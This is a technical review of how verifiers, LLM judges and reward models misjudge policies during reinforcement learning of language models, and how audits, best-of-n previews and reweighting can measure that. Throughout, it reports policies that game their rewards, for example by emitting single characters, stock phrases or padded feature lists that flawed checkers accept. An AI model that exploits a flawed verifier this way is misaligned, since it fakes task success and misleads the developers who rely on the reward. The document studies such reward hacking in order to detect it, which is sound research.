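Mahmoud and colleagues studied naturally occurring errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with a language model judging each answer against a rubric. The reference for the judge's decisions was a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). One pair of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which agreed with the panel on 76–83% of criteria before training. The other pair used GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. All other settings were identical.

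Every 25 training steps, the group compared the judge's verdicts on the policy's answers to 300 test prompts with those from the previous checkpoint. A criterion counts as newly credited if the judge accepts it now but did not accept it 25 steps earlier. The group defines

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

where the weights come from the rubric. Because all three panel members must reject a criterion before it counts as wrong, the group treats the result as a lower bound.

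Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward climbed sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The medical result under the weak judge was similar for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

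These percentages cover only the criteria newly credited in each interval, not everything the judge accepts, so they can rise without an increase in wrong credit. Suppose the judge newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight in an early interval, 39 of them wrongly. If it newly credits only 60 in a later interval, again 39 of them wrongly, the rate rises from 39% to 65% because genuine improvements have fallen from 61 to 21. The same curve can therefore come from a policy that has stalled or a judge that has become more error-prone.

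Results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark independent of both the judge and the panel, support the conclusion that the answers themselves got worse. The policy trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving through the final checkpoint.

Of the criteria that were wrongly credited, 36.0% were only partly met, including cases where a list was incomplete. In another 34.6%, the judge assumed content that the answer never stated, and in 29.4% it accepted something related but not specific enough. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but these proportions were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. In this setting, an early audit could have shown what kinds of error to expect, but not how many.

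The panel is expensive because each criterion needs three verdicts from frontier models at every checkpoint. The group therefore also proposes a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which it calculates from the policy's own probabilities.

### Judges in mathematics

There is a similar contrast between two small judges in mathematics. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a two-stage verifier in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, the first version of *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Hugging Face's answer matcher checked each answer first, and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge rechecked the ones it rejected. They compared an off-the-shelf judge with a version they had fine-tuned for verification. On a fixed set of rejected answers, fine-tuning had raised average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

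At each saved checkpoint, the group sampled 1,000 training prompts, generated responses and asked GPT-4o whether they were correct. With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward diverged sharply from GPT-4o's assessment after about 450 steps. The policy had begun to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. Its benchmark accuracy fell, and training eventually collapsed. With the off-the-shelf judge or the matcher alone, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

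The damage came late. The best checkpoint from the failed run averaged 58.1% on six benchmarks, close to the 58.3% for the off-the-shelf judge. A developer who stopped early would have lost very little, but the training reward gave no reason to stop. An audit after 300 steps might also have found nothing wrong.

The published curves compare average rewards, not error rates. Running the verifier on the same 1,000 responses would have given its recall and false-positive rate at each checkpoint with little extra work. The GPT-4o labels seem accurate enough. On 200 ordinary responses, they agreed closely with two human annotators' labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.933 (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1). The annotators did not check labels for the gibberish that appeared later.

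Gupta and Joshi list several other runs in which a policy found a flaw. In work by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted. Li and colleagues trained ten policies against a judge on the MATH problems, changing only the random seed, and five collapsed. Most of those five converged to empty answers within about 170 steps. Because the other five did not collapse, a developer who had trained only one policy could easily have concluded that the judge was safe.

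Rule-based checkers can fail in the same way. On a logic benchmark described by Gupta and Joshi, Helff and colleagues asked for general rules, but the checker tested only whether the predicted labels were correct. Policies learned to list the labels without finding a rule. The checker's reward and the true reward began to separate at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 on a ten-point scale. A weak check does not always make errors grow, though. In Zhang's runs with leaky MBPP tests, the amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps.

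The evidence is less direct for natural verifiers than for verifiers with planted flaws. Gupta and Joshi call drift a hypothesis for verifiers that compare answers with a reference, and note that researchers have not directly measured how often a policy produces exploitable false positives during training.

### Reward models that stay fixed

A process reward model scores each step of a solution or each action of an agent. A developer can train one before reinforcement learning and leave it fixed, as in the Atari experiment, or keep updating it as the policy changes. Cui and colleagues' method, PRIME, keeps updating it. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME derives its step-by-step rewards during training and requires labels only for final outcomes. Gupta and Joshi cite the PRIME work for the finding that a process reward model trained in advance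 loses accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeds, but they do not say how much.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a training run in which the reward model's score on validation data kept increasing while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. The reward model had been trained on 10,000 rollouts. According to the paper, the policy may have moved too far from the outputs the reward model was trained on, or 10,000 rollouts may have been too few for the reward model to generalise well.

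Only the first of these is drift in the strict sense, and the two curves can't distinguish it from the second. Labelling fresh outputs from both the starting policy and the current one would help. If the reward model is still accurate on the starting policy's outputs but not on the current policy's, the change in the policy caused the errors. If it is inaccurate on both, it was already weak when training began.

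A rising score can also reflect style instead of substance. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition problems with process reward models as the only source of reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, 43% of the reward gain disappeared when the responses were reworded. This test needs no reference labels, since rewording should not affect whether the reasoning is sound. However, it would miss a wrong step that earns credit in any phrasing.

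### Rewards from a majority vote

Some developers train without an answer key. The policy answers each prompt several times, and the verifier accepts the answers that match the most common one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) studied rewards of this kind and found early success followed by collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that in one majority-vote run, the accuracy of the rewards (the share of all acceptances and rejections that were correct) fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising.

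Rewards from a majority vote can start out accurate even when most of the majority answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a different run in which 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers usually differ from one another, so few of them match a wrong majority. If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong and the most common one appears three times, the vote wrongly accepts those three and correctly rejects the other five, for an accuracy of 62.5%. If training then makes the policy more consistent and all eight give the same wrong answer, the vote accepts all of them and its accuracy on that prompt falls to zero.

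Once a policy gives the same answer almost every time, the vote accepts nearly every answer, so its accuracy, its precision and the policy's success rate are nearly equal. If the run had reached that point, an accuracy of 0.48 would mean about half the answers were wrong.

This case differs from the others because the policy's answers also determine the answer key. The same answer can fail at step 10 and pass at step 200, so stored verdicts from an old audit become outdated, although its labels remain valid. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that training on small datasets prevents the collapse.

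### Explanations with an exact reference

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a program can score explanations exactly. The model has to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks an action. Each situation is described by ten features, with 124,416 possible combinations. For each decision, the program can list every minimal set of features that settles it. The true reward is high when the explanation cites the features that mattered and leaves out the rest. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with several imperfect verifiers, and the exact verifier also scored every rollout.

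One verifier rewarded explanations that cited enough features to settle the decision. It did not penalise irrelevant features, so citing almost every feature was a safe way to earn the reward. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. In the first run, the true reward on held-out examples fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the verifier's score ended at 0.940. Training with the exact reward raised the true reward to an average of 0.871 over two runs.

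The direction of the gap and its effect on rankings mattered more than its size. One verifier used an outdated version of the access rules and gave scores about 0.31 below the true reward at the end of training. The policy still reached 0.875, as good as with the exact reward, because the verifier mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO-style training depends on these comparisons within a group.

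A verifier that checked only the final decision gave nearly every rollout full marks almost immediately. The reward stayed high and stable, but 137 of the 150 steps produced no update, and the true reward ended at 0.714, slightly below its starting value.

In ten further runs on different software, with changes to the model and its settings, the verifier that ignored irrelevant features always produced a worse policy than exact rewards did. The loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and exceeded two standard errors in seven of the ten. None of the explanations the group tested accounted for the smaller effect, so the size of the loss is less certain than its direction.

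### Comparing the measurements

A reward gap does not determine either error rate. With rewards of 0 and 1,

reward gap = acceptance rate − success rate = false-positive rate × (1 − success rate) − (1 − recall) × success rate

If the verifier accepts 80% of answers and 60% are correct, the gap is 20 points. With recall of 100%, the false-positive rate is 50% and precision is 75%. With recall of 90%, the gap is the same, but the false-positive rate is 65% and precision is 67.5%. A gap of zero does not prove that the verifier is accurate, because it can wrongly accept as many answers as it wrongly rejects.

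The table groups the main trajectories by the quantity measured. Only figures for the same quantity are comparable, and even then the tasks and reference labels may differ.

| Quantity | Verifier | Policy and task | Reference label | Change | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Checker with a relative-error tolerance (Egashira and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, sums | Exact answer for all 256 rollouts per step | Rises to nearly 1 | About 50 |
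| False-positive rate | Checker that accepts certain lengths (Egashira and colleagues) | Same models and task | Same | Below 0.3 in most runs, about 0.5 in some | Up to 500 |
| Recall | Checker that rejects English (Egashira and colleagues) | Same models and task | Same | Starts near 0, then rises quickly | Up to 500 |
| Wrong share of newly credited criteria | GPT-4o-mini with rubrics (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, medicine and science | Unanimous rejection by three models | 39% to 65% in medicine, 63% to 75% in science | First to last checkpoint, 25 steps apart |
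| Wrong share of newly credited criteria | GPT-OSS-120B with rubrics (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Same model and tasks | Same | 15–21% in medicine, 19–28% in science, no upward trend | Same |
| Reward gap | Matcher plus fine-tuned judge (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | GPT-4o on 1,000 prompts per checkpoint | Small at first, then a sudden jump | About 450 |
| Reward gap | Logic checker that tests only labels (Helff and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi) | Language models, logic problems | Stricter check of the rule itself | Opens at about step 250, reaches 3.5 out of 10 | 500 |
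| Reward gap | Check for sufficient features (Arunkumar and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B, explanations of access rules | Exact enumeration | Ends at 0.27 (0.940 against 0.667) | 150 |
| Accuracy of all verdicts | Majority vote (*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*) | Language model trained without an answer key | Correct answers withheld from training | About 0.80 to 0.48 | About 260 |

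## What an audit before training can predict

Most of the runs in which errors grew used either a planted flaw or a model as judge. Zhang instead used ordinary unit tests to train small models on the MBPP programming tasks, with the main analyses preregistered. An audit of the starting model largely predicted where the tests would reward wrong programs during training. This is the best evidence so far that an early audit can remain useful, but its usefulness depends on what it measured.

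### An audit that held

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks under two separate rewards, one from the original MBPP tests and the other from the much larger set of extra tests in MBPP+. Training ran for 400 GRPO steps with five random seeds per reward, groups of eight rollouts and no KL penalty. Zhang repeated the design with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

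Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the starting model and ran both sets of tests on them. The audit gave each task a score:

leakiness = samples that pass MBPP but fail MBPP+ ÷ samples that pass MBPP

If the extra tests serve as the reference, a task's leakiness score is 1 minus the verifier's precision on that task. A task has no leakiness score if none of its samples passes the MBPP tests.

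During training, Zhang measured the same share among each task's rewarded rollouts. Across 216 tasks, this share had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the audit score (1 would mean that the two measures rank the tasks in the same order). The correlation was 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty, and 0.81 and 0.70 for the other two models. On the 77 tasks where the audit had found leaks, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Some of these failures were caused by faults in the extra tests rather than in the programs.

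The errors were concentrated enough that repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded rollouts. Leakiness scores from different starting models correlated at 0.69 to 0.75, so an audit of one small model gives a rough guide to which tasks are leaky for another.

The overall share of rewarded programs that were wrong barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The audit had estimated 15.3%. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for the deepseek model.

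Training with the weak tests did little harm to performance on tasks the models had not trained on. After 400 steps, the policy trained with the extra tests was ahead by 0.20 percentage points, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. Zhang had set 1.5 points in advance as the largest acceptable loss. However, both policies had improved by only about 2 points over the starting model, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain. The small improvement also suggests that training had not changed the models' behaviour much, which makes an audit done before training more likely to remain accurate.

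### Two averages for the same errors

Zhang also gives a figure of 8.82% for wrongly rewarded rollouts. The other numbers show that this is a share of all rollouts, although Zhang in one place describes it as a share of rewarded rollouts, which would seem to contradict the 14.5–15.2%.

With the original tests as the reward, 58.79% of rollouts were accepted. Of all rollouts, 49.97% passed both the original and the extra tests, and 8.82% passed only the original tests, so 15.0% of rewarded rollouts (8.82/58.79) were wrong. Zhang says the weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, which is the difference between the 58.79% acceptance rate and the 50.42% rate of the policy trained with the extra tests.

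Averaged over training, the verifier had a precision of 85% and a false-positive rate of about 18%. False positives made up 8.82% of all rollouts, and about half of all rollouts were wrong, so the verifier accepted about 17.6% of the wrong ones.

### Selection or learned exploitation

A policy can collect reward for wrong programs in two ways. It may keep making mistakes that the starting model already made and the tests accept, or it may learn to exploit the tests by favouring wrong programs that pass or finding new ones. Zhang looked for signs of exploitation and found none.

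Training had plenty of opportunity to reinforce wrong programs. In 12–14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was wrong, so all the positive advantage went to wrong code. If the policy had been learning from this, such groups should have become more common, but they did not. Zhang then ran fresh 800-step training runs with the two replication models and again found no growth. The evidence is strong for the deepseek model but weak for Llama, where a rise of about four points over the whole run would have gone undetected roughly 63% of the time.

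The most direct evidence comes from Zhang, who sampled new programs from the three starting models on 11 tasks where the same kind of error had persisted through training. On nine of the tasks (seven to ten, depending on how the models are averaged), the wrong programs that passed MBPP showed that error at least as often before training as after. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on one program that passed.

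Zhang concludes that training selected for errors the models already made. This conclusion is exploratory and covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing short functions. Larger models or longer tasks could offer more ways to exploit a test.

### A flat share and a rising rate

Zhang measures 1 minus precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Selection on a single prompt leaves this share unchanged even while the false-positive rate rises, as in the earlier example. Zhang's stable share therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the rising false-positive rates in other experiments.

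Let w be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, then

false-positive rate = w × acceptance rate ÷ (1 − (1 − w) × acceptance rate)

If w stays at 15%, the false-positive rate rises with the acceptance rate, from about 15% when the verifier accepts 55% of answers to 20% when it accepts 62% and 57% when it accepts 90%. In Zhang's main experiment, the acceptance rate under the original tests rose in all 15 runs, so the false-positive rate must also have risen for the two models whose w stayed flat.

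Part of the conflict remains. Egashira and colleagues' false-positive rates also started low, but in their "python" runs almost every accepted answer ended up wrong, so precision collapsed too. The difference probably depends on how many problems the same error works on. Writing "python" worked on every problem. A wrong MBPP program passes because the tests for its task omit a certain input, and the same mistake is of little use on other tasks. A per-prompt audit should stay most accurate when errors are specific to individual tasks, as they are in MBPP.

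### When zero errors means very little

Sixteen samples per task are enough to rank tasks but often too few to show that a particular task is safe. In each of the three models, Zhang found one task with a leakiness of zero on which more than half of the rewarded rollouts later turned out to be wrong. The starting models had rarely passed these tasks, so one of the zeros was based on four accepted samples and the other two on one each.

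If an audit finds no errors among k accepted samples, the upper end of the usual 95% interval for the true share of errors is

1 − 0.025^(1/k)

If a developer checks four accepted samples and finds no errors, the upper bound on the true share of errors is 0.60. With one sample the bound is 0.98, and with 16 it is still 0.21. Lowering it to 0.05 takes 72 accepted samples without an error. If the model passes a task a quarter of the time, the developer has to draw about 288 samples for that task.

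The rollouts produced during training contained wrong accepted programs on 74 tasks that the audit had marked as clean. Adding these tasks hardly changed the overall share of errors, so the audit was much better at estimating the total than at certifying individual tasks. Scores are least certain for the tasks that the starting model almost never passes, which are also the tasks where training can change the answers most.

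### Best-of-n sampling as a preview

An audit of ordinary samples measures the verifier's errors on the starting policy's answers. A developer can use best-of-n sampling to preview, without any training, how the verifier might perform on a policy optimised against it. For each prompt, the starting model produces n answers, the verifier scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, breaking ties at random. The developer then compares the verifier's scores for the kept answers with reference labels to measure its errors after selection. A larger n makes the selection stronger.

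With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the result is easy to calculate. If the acceptance rate on a prompt is a, the kept answer passes with probability

1 − (1 − a)^n

Best-of-n sampling keeps accepted answers in their original proportions, as does the optimum of KL-penalised training. In the earlier example, where the verifier accepts 22% of answers, best-of-8 raises acceptance to 86% and the false-positive rate to 54%, while precision remains 82%. A selection factor of 20 gives similar figures.

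Across prompts, precision can change, and a developer can predict the change from the original audit without drawing any more samples:

pooled precision at n = sum of pᵢ × (1 − (1 − aᵢ)^n) ÷ sum of (1 − (1 − aᵢ)^n)

where aᵢ and pᵢ are the acceptance rate and precision on prompt i. In the earlier example with one easy and one hard prompt, pooled precision falls from 93% at n = 1 to 85% at n = 8 and 63% at n = 64. As n grows, every prompt with any accepted answers gets the same weight, so pooled precision approaches the plain average of the per-prompt figures. The weak point is again the hard prompts, because an estimate based on one or two accepted answers eventually counts as much as one based on hundreds.

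Best-of-n reveals more about rubric judges and reward models, which give graded scores. As n increases, the kept answers have higher scores, and an ordinary audit has few labels in that range. A judge can be accurate on typical answers and still be wrong about the ones it scores highest. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes auditing this upper tail before deployment, using a diagnostic that requires independent ground truth.

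### What the curves show

The method has a long record with reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one. The true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

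true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The peak is at d = α ÷ 2β. The group calculated the divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still fitted. So in this setting, moderate values of n were enough to forecast what much stronger selection would do.

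Reinforcement learning followed a different formula, with log d in place of the second d, and needed far more KL divergence to reach the same point. A developer therefore can't use the divergence at which best-of-n peaks as a limit for training. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared the true score with the score from the reward model being optimised. A developer can better use the preview by finding the n whose average verifier score matches the training reward, though the match is imperfect. At first, reinforcement learning showed a larger gap between the two scores than best-of-n did, but it later reached a higher true score.

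The useful amount of selection also depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, whichever is smaller. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore extends the useful range of KL divergence by only about 0.7 nats, which is equivalent to roughly doubling n in best-of-n sampling. The theory assumes that true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, but the formula also fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

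*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reports more recent curves. In its smallest experiment, the answers were short programs made from six operations, and a program's true reward was the share of eight test cases it passed. A simple learned verifier scored programs by which operations they contained. The true reward of the programs it chose began at 0.08, peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, while the verifier's score kept rising. Selecting programs by running them achieved a true reward of 0.83. An audit that stopped at N = 128 would have covered only the rising part of the curve.

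The fall did not recur in a larger, preregistered version with about ten billion possible programs. In that version, the weak verifier's true reward levelled off at about 0.19, and a stronger verifier's was still rising at N = 4,096. Reddy M and Karmakar also tested two Claude models as judges of MBPP programs that they could not run. The programs the weaker judge chose scored 84% as high as the best available programs at N = 2, and 73% as high at N = 32. The stronger judge went from 86% to 82%, a change small enough to be chance. A falling curve is therefore a clear warning, but a flat or rising one gives little information about values of N beyond those tested.

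### What best-of-n leaves out

Best-of-n can return only answers that the starting model produces. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes, its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the starting model produces it and how many samples the developer draws. If an exploit appears once in 100,000 answers, 512 samples for one prompt have about a 0.5% chance of including it. With 512 samples for each of 250 prompts, the chance that it appears at least once is about 72%. Even then, it would typically win on only one or two prompts and hardly affect the average, so the highest-scoring answers are worth reading one by one.

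Even if the exploit appears, best-of-n can't show whether it will spread across prompts during training. Best-of-n selects a response for each prompt separately, so the exploit's success on one prompt doesn't make it more likely on the next, as it can in training.

Reddy M and Karmakar also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 400 GRPO steps against a learned verifier that stayed fixed. They had fitted the verifier to 1,600 programs from the starting model, each labelled by running the tests. The verifier's score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The reward from running the programs reached 0.62 partway through and then fell to 0.06, as the policy settled on answers of about 17 tokens that did almost nothing right. In this single run with a deliberately simple verifier, 1,600 accurate labels on the starting model's answers did not prevent the failure once the policy began to write different answers.

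### Generated test answers

A developer can also test the verifier before the policy finds its weaknesses. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this with fuzzing, a software engineering technique that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to provoke errors. The method starts from tasks with known answers and generates responses with specific faults, such as contradictory final answers, tool calls with the wrong arguments, or code that prints the expected result without computing it. It labels each response as correct or incorrect. The verifier under test and a stricter one then judge the same responses, and those that only the stricter one rejects show the developer what to fix.

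Ray first tried this on verifiers with deliberate bugs. These verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Ray then added checks one at a time. For mathematics, requiring a marked final answer cut the false-positive rate from 83% to 23%, a check for contradictions made no further difference, and a tighter numeric comparison removed the remaining errors.

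Ray then tested three open-source checkers:

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Answers it could parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 90 of 100 |
| SymPy-based checker | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 of 100 |
| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | No correct answers in the test | 0 of 80 |

All ten of math-verify's errors were on responses that mentioned the right value in passing without marking it as the final answer. Whether these responses count as wrong depends on how strictly the task defines an answer. The perfect-looking result for jsonschema is uninformative because it could not parse any of the responses. A fuzzing report therefore needs to include the share of responses the checker could parse as well as the error rates.

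Fuzzing can find errors that the starting model would trigger too rarely to show up in a sample, but it doesn't measure how common they will be. The 83% comes from responses that Ray designed to make the verifier fail, and a policy might never write most of them. A result of zero can also miss errors, because it covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to generate. The stricter verifier may also reject valid answers or miss the same errors as the one under test.

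Searching ordinary samples can expose a judge's errors better than asking a model for deceptive answers. When Reddy M and Karmakar asked a model to write subtly wrong programs, most of the programs were right, and the judge scored them below their true quality. They also searched 32 ordinary samples per problem. On 13% of the problems where the samples differed in quality, they found a program that the judge scored at 0.8 or more but that earned at most 0.2 when run. This search requires the true result for every sample, which is easy to get for code with good tests but hard to get for most other tasks.

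### Predicting when errors take over

A developer can't tell when a weakness will matter just from knowing that it exists and how often the starting model exploits it. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the reward, and finds that the initial exploit rate does not determine when this happens. Several other parts of the training setup also affect the course of a run. Two runs with the same setup can still differ, because chance affects both the sampled rollouts and the resulting updates. *SimHack* therefore predicts a range of possible steps instead of a single one.

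## Reweighting old labelled outputs to match the current policy

As training continues, the outputs in an audit of the starting model become less typical of the current policy, but their reference labels stay correct. The developer can therefore reuse these labels, without collecting new ones, by giving more weight to outputs that the current policy produces more often than the starting model did. This works while the two policies are similar. As they diverge, the old labels quickly become less useful, and the estimate of the verifier's error rates can be badly wrong with no obvious sign of the problem.

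### Weights and estimates

Reweighting assumes covariate shift. This assumption nearly holds by construction when the task and verifier are fixed, because whether an answer solves a problem doesn't depend on which policy wrote it, and a deterministic verifier always gives the same answer the same verdict. Majority-vote rewards are an exception.

The usual source for the correction is Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which weights each observation's term in the log-likelihood by the observation's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The correction matters when the fitted model is too simple to describe the data. A single false-positive rate is an extreme case, since it assigns every wrong answer the same chance of passing. Maximising the weighted likelihood then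 estimates this rate as a weighted average of the pass/fail outcomes on wrong answers.

In most applications the two probabilities are unknown. A language model, however, assigns a probability to every answer, so the developer can run each stored answer through both models and calculate

weight = exp(log-probability under the current policy − log-probability under the old policy)

An answer with a log-probability of −120.0 under the old policy and −118.5 under the current one gets a weight of e^1.5, or about 4.5. The formula assumes that the mix of prompts hasn't changed, and both probabilities must reflect the temperature and other sampling settings in use. The estimates then replace counts with sums of weights:

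- False-positive rate = weight of wrong accepted outputs ÷ weight of all wrong outputs
- Recall = weight of correct accepted outputs ÷ weight of all correct outputs
- Precision = weight of correct accepted outputs ÷ weight of all accepted outputs

These estimates are called self-normalised because multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves them unchanged.

In the earlier selection example, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 51% as the acceptance rate rose from 22% to 85%. Every accepted answer became 3.86 times as likely and every rejected answer 0.19 times as likely. Applying these weights to the original 1,000 labels gives:

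| Kind of answer | Labels | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 180 | 3.86 | 695 |
| Correct, rejected | 20 | 0.19 | 4 |
| Wrong, accepted | 40 | 3.86 | 154 |
| Wrong, rejected | 760 | 0.19 | 147 |

The false-positive rate is 154 out of 301, or 51%, which is exactly the true value. Recall (99%) and precision (82%) also match their true values. A real audit would add sampling error. Half of the weight in the false-positive rate comes from only 40 labels, so its standard error would be about 4 percentage points.

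### How quickly old labels lose value

The usual measure of what remains is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

The effective sample size equals the number of labels when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single label carries all the weight. In the selection example, the 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 302. The reduction depends on which rate is being estimated. The 800 wrong answers have an effective sample size of only 145, but the 220 accepted answers all have the same weight, so the effective sample size for the precision estimate stays at 220.

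The effective sample size is approximately n divided by the mean squared weight. Suppose that the log-weights of the old outputs follow a normal distribution with variance s². The weights must average 1, which sets the mean log-weight at −s²/2. The KL divergence is then s²/2 and the mean squared weight is exp(s²), so

effective sample size = n × exp(−s²) = n × exp(−2 × KL)

For other distributions the loss can be smaller, but there is a limit. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates a general inequality which implies that the mean squared weight is at least exp(KL). The effective sample size therefore can't exceed about n × exp(−KL). For 2,000 labels, the two formulas give:

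| KL divergence (nats) | Normal log-weights | Upper limit for any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,637 | 1,810 |
| 0.5 | 736 | 1,213 |
| 1 | 271 | 736 |
| 2 | 37 | 271 |
| 3 | 5 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 13 |

A value below 1 means that the sample is probably too small to contain the outputs that should dominate the estimate.

The selection example has a KL divergence of 0.90 nats. Its actual effective sample size is 302 labels, which lies between the normal formula's 165 and the upper limit of 407. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reweighting ordinary responses to represent best-of-256 selection reduced the effective sample size from 3,973 prompts to about 25. The divergence in that case is about 4.5 nats, for which the normal formula gives less than 1 and the upper limit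 is 42.

Long answers make the problem worse because the log-weight is a sum over tokens. If each token's contribution varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 37% of the number of labels for 100-token answers and 0.7% for 500-token answers.

Effective sample size can be too pessimistic. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that roughly exp(KL) samples are needed when the log-weights are close to their average under the new distribution. Variance-based calculations often give a much larger number. At a KL of 5 nats, exp(KL) is about 148, but the sample size in the proof includes a margin that grows with the spread of the log-weights, and accuracy improves slowly beyond the threshold. In the bound restated in *Beyond exponential tilting*, halving the leading error term takes 16 times as many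 samples.

### A test on Wordle

A LessWrong post, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, compares reweighted estimates with direct measurements. Its author trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to play Wordle with a fixed list of 156 words, which is short enough to calculate every probability exactly. One policy played 2,000 games and chose a random word 15% of the time, so every valid word had some chance of being chosen. The author then reweighted these games to estimate how other policies would score on a flawed reward that gave more credit for a correct letter in the wrong place than in the right place.

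A policy counted as hacking if it scored higher than its starting model on the flawed reward but lower on a true score that favoured fast solutions. The table gives effective sample size as a share of the 2,000 games:

| Policy | Effective sample size | Estimated reward | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift | 64% | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 |
| Trained on the flawed reward, no hacking | 48% | 0.396 | 0.382 |
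| Worse player | 12% | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Better player | 3% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Hacking, mild version | 0% | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Hacking, solves more games | 0% | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Hacking, solves few games | 0% | 0.525 | 0.525 |

Every estimate was close when the effective sample size was above 5% of the old games, a threshold set in advance. For all three hacking policies, this share rounded to 0.00, so fewer than ten of the 2,000 games effectively counted. Two of the estimates below the threshold were still exactly right, but a developer could not have used the old games to tell which two.

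A low effective sample size shows that the current policy is far from the old one, whatever the reason. The better player also fell below the threshold. In a comparison of one hacking policy with a benign policy whose weights had a similar variance, none of six measures based on the weights met the preset test for detecting hacking specifically.

This is one author's small experiment with a single random seed. Seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning failed, so the author trained the hacking policies to imitate a scripted player. A policy that learns to hack during reinforcement learning might stay closer to the old policy. The experiment also estimated average reward, whereas estimating an error rate would require true labels.

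### Answers missing from the old sample

If the audit contains no example of a certain kind of answer, no weight can bring it back.

Take the usual sample of 1,000 labels and a trick so rare in the starting policy, at once in 100,000 answers, that the sample contains no example. Now suppose that 30% of the current policy's answers use the trick, that all of these are wrong, and that the verifier accepts them all. The other 70% have the same mix as before:

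| | Reweighted estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 22% | 45% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 38% |
| Precision | 82% | 28% |

Every labelled answer is now 0.7 times as likely as before. The weights are all equal, so normalising them removes the factor of 0.7, and the effective sample size is the full 1,000.

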